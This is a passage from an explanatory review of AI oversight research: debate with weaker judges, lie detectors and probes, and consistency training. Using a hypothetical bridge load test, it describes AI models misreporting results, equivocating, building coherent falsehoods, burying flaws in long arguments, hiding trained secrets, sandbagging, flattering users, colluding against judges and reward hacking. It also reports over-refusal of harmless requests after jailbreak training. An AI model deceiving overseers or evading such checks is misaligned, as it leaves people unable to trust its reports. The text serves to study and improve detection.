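Adding judges improved accuracy when the judges were people, but not when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Enlarging panels of models from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

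A judge can also decline to decide. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy was 94%. At the same confidence level, accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment was 74%. Confidence was informative in both experiments, but a tester would need to know how reliable it is for the questions being tested.

### How far behind can the judge be?

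In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for a general relationship between ability and success. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They ran debates with many combinations of judge and debaters and fitted two more Elo ratings, one for judging accurately and one for getting the judge to choose wrongly.

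On TruthfulQA questions, judges with greater general ability were more accurate, but more able debaters were neither better nor worse at misleading them. This would be expected if both debaters improve equally and their improvements cancel out. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a judge could oversee a model with a general rating 400 points higher. In Chatbot Arena, a model with that lead would win about ten votes out of eleven. In debate, both debaters would have this lead over the judge, and the estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the debaters' ability had almost no effect, the low rate reflects how poorly the weaker models judged.

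This doesn't quite agree with Khan and colleagues, who found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. The subject matter doesn't explain the difference, because the sets on which Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern include QuALITY, the reading questions that Khan and colleagues used. But general ability and persuasiveness aren't the same, and best-of-N selected arguments specifically for persuasiveness.

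*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including maths, programming and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes that study's gains from debate over a single adviser as smaller than those in the reading experiments. Carro and colleagues report that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone. It could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

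This suggests that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not too weak. The 2026 results only partly fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash solved a fifth as many puzzles as its debater and still gained 14 points, probably because it could check a specific objection even when it couldn't solve the puzzle. How much weaker the judge can be therefore depends on how hard the objections are to check, which a general rating doesn't measure.

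### Does honesty keep its advantage as both sides improve?

The hopeful argument for debate is that a model that becomes better at lying also becomes better at exposing lies. If its opponent is a copy, the two should stay evenly matched however capable they become. For the judge to remain accurate, four things have to be true:

- Both debaters improve at the same rate.
- Honesty gives an advantage between equals, and this doesn't shrink as they improve.
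- The judge can recognise the better argument, even if the judge improves more slowly.
- The debaters keep competing instead of cooperating against the judge.

Debaters are more likely to improve equally if they are copies of one model, since they have the same knowledge and can have the same search budget. But a model can be better in one role than in another. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, and the critic still dominated until they limited the length of its responses. Language models may also have more room to improve as liars, because their training so far has favoured honesty. GPT-4 performed poorly as a dishonest adviser, and wrong advisers gained a lot from best-of-N, which both suggest this.

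The best evidence that honesty keeps its advantage is the tournament by Khan and colleagues, in which the advantage grew with skill. The flat results for debaters in Engels and colleagues' experiments are consistent with a constant advantage. Neither study includes debaters far beyond human ability, so neither can show that the trend continues. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that there may be a winning dishonest strategy that its human debaters didn't discover. Obfuscated arguments could be one, because the honest side may be unable to find the flaw even when the two sides are equally skilled.

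Carro and colleagues offer some evidence against the advantage, from panels in which three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts. Outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where they gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8%. These judges were following instructions about what to believe and weren't trying to win a debate, so the result is better evidence about conformity than about whether lies are harder to defend.

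The assumption about the judge has the most evidence against it. Human judges and the stronger model judges often benefited from debaters who knew more than they did. Gemma and the judges in the two unsuccessful pairs did not, and the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was hard to convince of the truth. Evenly matched debaters don't fix this, because if a judge is as likely to accept a lie as its refutation, the honest side has no advantage at any level of skill.

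There is much less evidence about whether debaters will keep competing. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because attacking earned more reward. This kept the debaters competing, but the critic also learned to quibble with correct answers. Engels and colleagues warn that more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and their experiments assume that the debaters compete.

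## Which kinds of dishonesty does each method catch?

Even the best opponent can only point out contradictions that exist, and some kinds of dishonesty produce fewer than others. Suppose a bridge had to hold 40 tonnes in a load test but held only 30. An AI model has the full test record and tells the bridge's owner that the bridge passed. The statement is false, but the model could have arrived at it in several ways.

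Suppose an inspector who hasn't seen the record can run four tests:

- *A negation pair.* The inspector asks how likely it is that the bridge passed and, separately, how likely it is that it didn't.
- *A paraphrase pair.* The inspector asks both "Did the bridge pass the load test?" and "Was the load test successful?"
- *A probe.* The inspector reads from the model's activations whether it represents "the bridge passed" as true.
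- *Cross-examined copies.* The inspector questions isolated copies of the model about its claim.

### A careless error

Suppose the model took the required load from the wrong row of a table, the one for footbridges, which gives 25 tonnes. It sincerely believes the bridge passed. It gives the negation pair 95% and 5% and answers yes to both paraphrases. A probe's reading of the model's belief also matches its answer. None of these tests suggests dishonesty, which is correct, but they don't reveal that the bridge is unsafe.

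Cross-examination is more likely to find the mistake. One copy says the bridge held 30 tonnes. Another, asked to look up the requirement for a road bridge, finds the right row and says 40. The inspector now knows the claim is false, but a liar's copies could have given the same two answers, so only the probe could show whether the model believed what it said.

Text alone may be enough to separate lies from mistakes. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed each suspected lie with a fixed list of 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to its subject. Some were about lying in general, some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some had no right answer, including one in an invented language. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation and gave the answers to a simple classifier, which they had trained on answers from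 GPT-3.5 when it was instructed either to lie or to tell the truth.

The classifier learns which answers liars tend to give. It isn't a consistency check, because it applies no rule about how the answers should be related. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, was above 0.99 on lies about subjects that weren't in its training data. Guessing would score 0.5.

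A test with planted falsehoods gives the most relevant result for the careless error. The researchers took models that were answering honestly, replaced their correct answers with wrong ones, and asked the 48 questions. The classifier still gave a low probability of lying, so it was not simply detecting false statements. The planted answers weren't quite sincere mistakes, though, because the models knew the right answers and hadn't written the wrong ones.

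The detector probably picked up a tendency to go on lying. Its scores correlated strongly with how often the model would lie in its next answers (between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the type of question). It could miss a model that had lied once and was then instructed to be truthful. It also did less well, with an AUROC of 0.76, in role-play where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as playing a pet-shop salesperson who hides a dog breed's health problems. With only the factual questions, the AUROC in these scenarios was 0.53, since someone who lies to sell a dog has no reason to lie about unrelated facts. A model that lies only about the bridge might be similarly hard to detect.

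### Saying what the listener expects

The owner writes, "I assume the bridge passed, since we open on Monday." The model represents the bridge as having failed but agrees with the owner. With that remark still in the conversation, the model may give consistent but false answers to both a neutral negation pair and a neutral paraphrase pair.

A fixed test can catch this by changing what the listener seems to expect. The inspector asks one copy, "It passed, didn't it?" and another, "It failed, didn't it?" A model that agrees both times has contradicted itself. Paraphrases also work if one comes from an owner who wants to open the bridge and the other from an insurer who suspects it is unsafe. Someone has to think of these expectations beforehand, but they are common enough to list.

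Cross-examination is easier here because the inspector can ask about the figures instead of the result. The owner has expressed a view only about the result, so a copy that is merely sycophantic has little reason to change the figures. Once the copies have answered 30 and 40, the inspector doesn't need to ask whether the bridge passed.

A probe might also show that the model doesn't believe its answer. But an unsupervised probe may detect the owner's opinion instead, as happened with Alice's and the professor's opinions in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues.

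The classifier based on unrelated questions at first scored 0.42, worse than guessing, on lies in which the model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The score rose to 0.74 when Pacchiardi and colleagues gave the classifier the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers. Agreeing with the user had apparently changed the model's confidence in its later answers but seldom changed the answers.

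It is also hard to show that a model is lying when it agrees with a listener. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled answers in 12 settings designed to make models lie. They first counted a model as flattering the user if it changed its answer to match the user's view. Many of these changes turned out to be random. Adding a hint sometimes moved the answer towards the user's view and sometimes away from it, but the labels counted only the changes towards it.

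An inspector with many test reports could correct for this by counting changes in both directions. If a hint changes 20 answers to agree with the owner and 18 to disagree, nearly all the changes are noise, but if the counts are 20 and 2, most of the changes are not noise.

### Equivocating on "passed"

Perhaps the model says the bridge "passed" and means only that it did not collapse during the test, while the owner understands that it met the requirement. The claim is true in the first sense and false in the second, and the model uses whichever sense suits the question.

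The negation pair reveals no contradiction if both answers use the same sense of the word. The paraphrase pair's result depends on its wording. "Was the load test successful?" is as vague as the original, so the model can answer yes to both. "Did the bridge hold the load that the test required?" rules out the second meaning, so the model must answer no or lie outright. If it answers no, it can still add that the two questions weren't paraphrases. Whoever writes the pairs in advance has to guess which word will have a double meaning.

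A probe may miss the dishonesty either way. If the model represents "passed" as meaning "didn't collapse", it may also represent the sentence as true. The sentence is dishonest because it will lead the owner to a false conclusion that it doesn't state.

Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination for this case. The inspector asks a copy whether "passed" means that the bridge held 40 tonnes. If the copy says yes, the claim is false, and the inspector can prove it from the record. If it says no, the owner learns that "passed" meant very little. If some copies say yes and others no, the inspector can quote the contradiction. This is like asking, in the debate about primes, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

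Few measurements are available to test this reasoning, because tests of lie detectors mostly leave out equivocation. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* (2026) describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams, including the research group itself, built detectors for lies told by three families of models. EleutherAI notes that current benchmarks work best when a model makes a definite claim that testers can compare with its belief. In long tasks, a model may instead mislead people by leaving something out or by slanting a report in which no single statement is clearly false. Hopkins and colleagues add that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

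### A coherent falsehood

Now suppose the model claims that the bridge held 42 tonnes and changes everything that depends on the number. The engineers loaded the bridge with lorries weighing 6 tonnes each, and the deck sagged by half a millimetre per tonne, so the model changes the number of lorries from five to seven and the sag from 15 millimetres to 21. It answers the negation and paraphrase pairs consistently. Copies that know the altered figures all repeat them, and the figures satisfy a rule relating sag to load.

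Any check on outputs can catch a false story only if the story contains a contradiction, while a probe of the model's activations could catch one that doesn't. If the model still represents the true load, its activations could differ from its words even when the words are perfectly consistent. This is the best argument for reading activations, but it applies only if the probe has found the model's own belief rather than the false story or a human simulator's answers.

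#### Probes on models with something to hide

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested probes on 13 models, each trained to hide a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of doing badly on maths questions in English. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. For comparison, the researchers also gave ordinary models instructions or other reasons to lie about trivia.

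They tried the list of unrelated questions and two probes. A standard probe, trained on labelled honest and deceptive statements, read the model's activations during its reply. A "did you lie" probe read them when the model answered that question about its last message. The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

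| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On trained lies, the standard probe scored a lie higher than an honest answer 75% of the time, but its accuracy in classifying answers was close to chance. This was partly because the researchers had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a probe of this kind caught at least 96% of lies at that setting. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set that study's threshold, and after they corrected it the figure was 73.2%.

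When the researchers gave models the secret about gender through instructions instead of training, the standard probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so training wasn't the only reason for the decline. The "did you lie" probe reached 0.85, so its later drop probably came from the training.

A separate model that read both the reasoning and the answers did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. They needed the reasoning as evidence of lying, since a model may have learned to deny something without believing it is true.

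Testing a lie detector is circular, because researchers have to know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test it only on lies they can identify some other way. A probe would be most valuable for catching a model that lies consistently in everything it writes, including its reasoning, but the probe's answer is also hard to check in that case.

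#### What transfers from one lie to another

On prompted lies, all the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested did better with more capable models. It is much less clear that a detector trained on one kind of lie can recognise another. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to say whether they had lied, using half the types of lie in their collection. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than the same model without the training. They report that Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, also found poor transfer between types of lie.

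Detectors seemed to transfer better between lies that looked similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, since both claimed to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't do well on role-play. In the bridge example, a detector trained on models that flattered the owner might miss a model that had altered the test record.

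Larger models sometimes did well without training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about the lies. But in the direct version of this test, the model also saw the instructions that had pressured it, which an inspector usually wouldn't have.

In the July contest, all five linear probes that EleutherAI examined afterwards gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one dataset. The organisers' baseline, which used unrelated questions, averaged an AUROC of only 0.567. EleutherAI's own method reached 0.926 on the validation data without using activations. It had a smaller model answer each question from its own knowledge, list the claims in the suspect model's reply, and judge whether any were false or misleading.

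Such a method works because models know many of the same things. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The suspect model knew the answers to half of the questions, and three judges could partly tell which half, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Each judge was probably using its own knowledge to estimate what another model would know. This doesn't help with the bridge, because no model learned from its training data how much one particular bridge held last week.

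#### A contradiction that no rule would look for

One of Cooney and colleagues' checks suggests another way to catch a careful liar. The model had a secret belief that the user was a woman. When they asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When they asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information.

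The translation request and the question about gender aren't negations or paraphrases of each other, so a standard list of pairs would miss the conflict, but an adaptive questioner who suspected the secret could look for it. A single feminine ending proves little, because even a model with no opinion usually has to choose a gender. In a set of such tests, the newer of the two models tested behaved as if it held the belief 78% of the time, and the older one 60%. These figures include cases where the belief appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a questioner who saw only the answers would find fewer.

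### Questions the liar did not expect

The inspector could look for a detail that the model forgot to alter. *Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, describes a test of this idea on people, published in 2009. Researchers interviewed pairs of friends separately about a restaurant lunch. Some pairs had eaten lunch together, and the others were told to pretend that they had. Everyone had a chance to prepare.

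The interviewer began with questions that people expect, such as what the pair had done in the restaurant. Comparing the two people's answers to these questions didn't distinguish liars from truth-tellers better than chance. The interviewer also surprised them by asking where the nearest other diners had been sitting and having each person sketch the room. These answers and drawings matched less well between liars than between truth-tellers, which let the researchers classify up to 80% of pairs correctly.

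The result with expected questions fits how groups of liars behave. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, report that liars plan their answers together, keep them simple and vague, and are often as consistent as truth-tellers. A terrorist training manual that police found in Manchester in 2000 recommends practising answers to a list of likely questions.

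A model or developer that knows a fixed set of consistency checks can prepare for the questions. To pass the 48 unrelated questions, a lying model needs 48 suitable answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped that questions without a right answer would be harder to prepare for, but a finite list of those has the same weakness. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently.

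A liar who can't anticipate each question can still prepare for all of them by working out a complete false world and answering from it. People find this hard, but a model with enough time to reason could invent a full record for a bridge that held 42 tonnes, down to the order in which the lorries arrived.

#### How far the human result carries over

Evidence from people is mixed on whether unexpected questions help detect lies. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, found that such questions did not raise interviewers' accuracy above chance. The 80% in the restaurant experiment came from comparing two people's answers, not from an interviewer's impression of one person. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars who planned to install a computer virus gave answers as plausible and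 detailed as those of people with an innocent plan.

Asking about obscure details doesn't necessarily catch liars better than asking about central ones. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports an experiment in which people were interviewed repeatedly, had to answer quickly, and didn't know that there would be another interview. Liars contradicted themselves more than truth-tellers did, but inconsistent answers about minor details identified them no better than those about the main events.

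Two copies of a model resemble the separated pair in the restaurant experiment, but they share the same tendencies and may invent the same detail, whereas two people improvising will often imagine different rooms. Suppose an unexpected question has two plausible answers, such as which end of the bridge the first lorry came from. Two people who guess at random agree half the time. If each copy gives one particular answer 90% of the time, the copies agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Over ten such questions, the people would agree on every answer about 0.1% of the time, and the copies about 14% of the time.

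If the model generates text without randomness, copies that get the same question in the same context will always agree. The inspector then has to vary the wording or take the copies from different points in the conversation.

Human liars also have to remember what they have said, monitor their behaviour and suppress the truth at the same time. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment that made this harder by having people tell their stories in reverse. Observers then recognised 60% of the lies, compared with 42% without the reversal. A language model can reread the whole conversation before each answer, so there is little reason to expect the same effect.

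People who had lunch in the restaurant can remember the room, but an honest model has only the test record to go on. If the record doesn't show which end the first lorry came from, honest copies may guess and contradict one another. The unexpected questions therefore have to be about facts an honest model would have, such as the time of the test or the names of the engineers who signed the record.

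Another interviewing technique depends less on human memory. The interviewer holds back a piece of evidence and first asks about the events around it, so a liar may contradict the evidence without knowing it exists. Vrij and colleagues report that interviewers trained in this technique judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained ones. In the bridge example, the evidence might be a photograph showing five lorries on the deck. If the inspector asks for the number of lorries before mentioning the photograph, the model that changed five to seven will contradict it. This works even when the model's story is perfectly consistent, but the inspector needs to have the photograph.

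### Burying the flaw in a long argument

In the last version, the model admits that the load was 30 tonnes but argues that this was equivalent to more than 40 under standard conditions. It applies ten corrections, for the temperature, the position of the lorries, the age of the steel and so on, each of which raises the figure by 3%:

$$30 \times 1.03^{10} \approx 40.3$$

If one of the corrections shouldn't apply, the result is 39.1 tonnes and the bridge fails. The model has information that the bridge failed, so at least one correction must be wrong, but it doesn't have enough information to identify which.

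Negation and paraphrase pairs find no contradictions about either the result or the separate corrections. As with other obfuscated arguments, the copies agree with one another and can't reveal a flaw they haven't located.

A probe could be more useful here. The model believes each correction is probably right but doesn't believe the conclusion, so the inspector should use the probe on the conclusion. If the probe shows disbelief, the inspector knows not to trust the argument, though not what is wrong with it. The simplest response would be to repeat the test with 40 tonnes.

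This works only if the model keeps its belief about the bridge separate from the argument. Hopkins and colleagues studied false explanations by showing models examples in which a star always marked the right answer, then starring a wrong one. Models chose the starred answer and justified it with subject-matter reasons, without mentioning the star. Even detectors trained on these explanations missed some of them. This may be because the processing that writes the explanation has no access to the cause of the choice, so it makes up a plausible reason instead of hiding the real one. If the model has convinced itself that the ten corrections are true, a probe's reading will match the report, and the model is mistaken rather than lying.

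### The five cases compared

The table assumes that the probe reads the model's own belief, which no current method can guarantee, and that the copies are fully isolated.

| What went wrong | Negation pair | Paraphrase pair | Probe on activations | Cross-examined copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Consistent | Usually consistent | Shows that the model believes its claim | Can expose the error, but can't show whether it was a lie |
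| Saying what the listener expects | Consistent, unless each question suggests its own answer | Consistent, unless the listener's opinion changes | Could show disbelief | Probably give the true figures if the listener has no view on them |
| Equivocating on "passed" | Consistent | Violation only if one wording fixes the meaning | May show belief, because the claim is true in one sense | Have to define "passed" or disagree about it |
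| Coherent falsehood | Consistent | Consistent | Could show disbelief | Agree, unless a question reaches a detail that the model didn't alter or evidence that it doesn't know about |
| Flaw buried in a long argument | Consistent | Consistent | Could show disbelief in the conclusion, but not where the flaw is | Agree, and don't know where the flaw is |

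## What happens when a model is trained to pass the test?

The inspector's four tests work best on a model that hasn't been trained on them. Suppose the developer runs the same tests during training and rewards the model for avoiding contradictions. If the model's answers are that the bridge passed, that it held 30 tonnes, and that it needed to hold 40, the model can remove the contradiction either by correcting "passed" to "failed" or by changing 30 to 42. Both changes earn the full reward because the rule only compares the answers with one another.

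The inspector learns less from a pass when the model has been trained to pass the test. Suppose an honest model always passes, and training raises a dishonest model's chance of passing from 10% to 95%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is dishonest by 0.95 instead of 0.1.

A model trained on a fixed list of consistency rules can learn to satisfy those rules and remain inconsistent elsewhere. An opponent that trains alongside the model can move on to whatever contradictions remain. But the opponent's reward comes from a judge, and if the judge never changes, both the model and the opponent can learn its weaknesses.

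### Does one kind of consistency bring others?

Developers can train a model on only a finite number of checks, so it matters whether an improvement on one check carries over to others. Fluri and colleagues investigated this with their forecasting questions, using prompts as a simple substitute for training. In one prompt, they told the model to write down the opposite of the question and then answer both together, so that it would reason about the same pair whichever question it received. In another, they told it to restate the question in a standard form and answer that version.

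The table shows how often violations were above 0.2.

| Model and prompt | Negation (175 pairs) | Paraphrase (104 questions) | Bayes' rule (51 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
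| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

With the negation prompt, GPT-4's large negation violations fell from 19 pairs to 5. Its paraphrase violations rose from 13 questions to 18, and its violations of Bayes' rule rose from 30 sets to 35. These increases could easily be due to chance. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's violations of Bayes' rule fell from 35 sets to 26.

Fluri and colleagues describe GPT-4's paraphrase consistency as slightly worse and its consistency with Bayes' rule as not significantly changed. They count this as a small amount of evidence that improving results on one check doesn't necessarily improve consistency in general. The paraphrase prompt didn't clearly improve consistency even on paraphrases, partly because the model didn't always arrive at the same restatement. Fluri and colleagues think they probably hadn't found the right prompt.

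Prompting is a limited substitute for training because it leaves the model unchanged. The negation prompt also makes the check easier to pass without improving the forecasts. A model that answers both questions together can choose any probability for the first and subtract it from 100% to get the second.

### Training a model to ignore the listener's opinion

A consistency rule can specify which answer has to change. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used such a rule at Google DeepMind to train models not to agree with a user's wrong opinion. They paired each plain multiple-choice question with a version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The training target was the model's own response to the plain question, so training changed only how the model handled the version with the opinion.

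They compared two methods. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced, works on outputs. The model first answers the plain question, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same response when the user's opinion is present. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on activations and minimises

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{opinion}}) - h_{\text{initial}}(x_{\text{plain}})\|^2\,\big]$$

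Here $h_\theta$ stands for the activations of the model being trained and $h_{\text{initial}}$ for those of the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the shared text at the end of the two prompts.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions that the researchers hadn't used for training.

| Model | Before | After ACT | After BCT |
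|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Accuracy on the plain questions changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model, gained much less than the others, and its gain from ACT was within the margin of error. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5-turbo instead of its own lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

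The test questions were new, but they contained the same kind of hint as in training, a stated opinion. The results therefore don't show whether the models would resist a subtler influence, such as whether the bridge's owner or its insurer is asking.

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini then answered only 73.1% of a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1%.

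A developer can't infer from a model's consistent outputs that its activations are consistent too. When Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to Gemma 3 4B, its activations on the two versions of a question moved further apart during training. This may be harmless, since a model might have to represent the user's opinion to ignore it.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes the model behaves well on the plain question. A model that falsely tells everyone the bridge passed would learn to keep saying so. Irpan and colleagues warn that the training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by keeping only examples in which the original behaviour was safe. To do the same for honesty, a developer would need to know which plain answers were honest.

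### What does coherence optimisation guarantee?

ICM goes further than consistency training and chooses a whole set of answers because they fit together. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of method, but it applies when some correct answers are available. Let $\chi$ be the coherence of a set of answers, measured as the base-2 logarithm of their joint probability under the starting model. Then $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using that model. If a set of answers has accuracy $a$ on all the questions and $a_{\text{train}}$ on $N$ randomly chosen ones with known answers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

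$$|a - a_{\text{train}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 known answers and $\delta$ is 5%. If the chosen answers take 100 bits to describe, their accuracy on all the questions is within about 10 percentage points of their accuracy on the known ones. If they take 1,000 bits, the margin grows to 32 points. Coherence therefore makes the known answers more informative, but the formula gives no guarantee if there are no known answers.

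In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee comes from the starting model whose predictions are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained language model, since it has learned from the largest available sample of text. The theorem gives only a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases, so it doesn't show that coherence beats other ways of using unlabelled questions, and the researchers haven't compared coherence with those methods. They conjecture that coherence also works without labels because the starting model already contains the information from its training data, so answers that fit the model also fit those data.

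The important assumption for honesty is that the starting model's predictions favour the truth. Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that a conspiracy theory might also be coherent. They reply that such a theory would conflict with much of what the model learned in pretraining, but they leave open whether this conflict is enough to single out the truth. The reply is less convincing for the bridge, because nothing in the training data contradicts the claim that one particular bridge held 42 tonnes last week.

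#### Detecting deception and rewarding coherence

Coherence did help to detect deception in an experiment where nobody had trained the deceiver to be coherent. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five related maths problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it assessed them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately.

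Qiu and colleagues argue that making answers plausible together across many contexts is equivalent to being truthful. This claim is too strong, since a model could develop a detailed, coherent falsehood. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the score might not detect deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

They also used coherence as a training signal without changing the model's weights. A small Llama model repeatedly answered 100 school maths questions, using its answers to some of them as examples for the others. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but picking the best round afterwards overstates the result because some rounds score well by chance.

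In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but inaccurate. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's starting context, but the text still sometimes became unnatural after many rounds. One of their remedies is to stop early. Deciding when to stop requires measuring accuracy or readability, because coherence may keep rising as the answers get worse.

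### Training debaters against each other

Khan and colleagues improved their debaters by choosing the most persuasive of several arguments, without training them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters themselves, on the same kind of reading questions. They used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

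1. They fine-tuned it on debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. Copies of the model debated each other. The researchers generated different speeches for the same side and estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate.
3. They trained the model to prefer speeches that led to greater confidence, and then repeated the process.

The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. After they trained the debaters, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, even though the reward never used the correct answers. They found no such improvement when they trained single advisers to persuade the same judge.

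In a third arrangement, the judge read arguments from two advisers side by side, one for each answer, but neither adviser saw what the other had written. This closed most of the gap between a single adviser and a debate. Much of debate's advantage may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides, and less from the debaters' replies to each other. However, the judge's accuracy in this arrangement didn't rise as the advisers became more persuasive.

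Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which was more capable than the debaters and lacked only access to the story, so they didn't test a weak judge. They also assigned the sides, so the model learned to defend wrong answers as well as right ones. The judge's verdicts improved, but a developer who wanted an honest model would still have to use those verdicts to reward correct answers.

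Kenton and colleagues came closer to this in 2026, because their solver chose its own answer and the verdict determined its reward. Carro and colleagues credit them with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task well) compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at maths but taught debaters to exploit the judge.

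The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments was frozen, so it couldn't learn from the arguments that had misled it. Other researchers have fine-tuned a weak supervisor on the debaters' arguments, which would let the supervisor adapt too. But a judge that learns from the debaters may also learn from their misleading arguments, unless some other source shows which side was right.

### Can debaters learn the right answers from verdicts?

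Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and argues for its answer, and a Responder argues against it. Both see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The researchers count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

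In the first example, the same question comes up in every round. The Proposer chooses yes or no and one of two arguments. If it uses the good argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. If it uses the bad one, the judge adopts the Responder's answer. Suppose a lazy Responder always agrees with the Proposer. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. The judge then accepts the wrong answer, so the Proposer never has a reason to change. On average, the Proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

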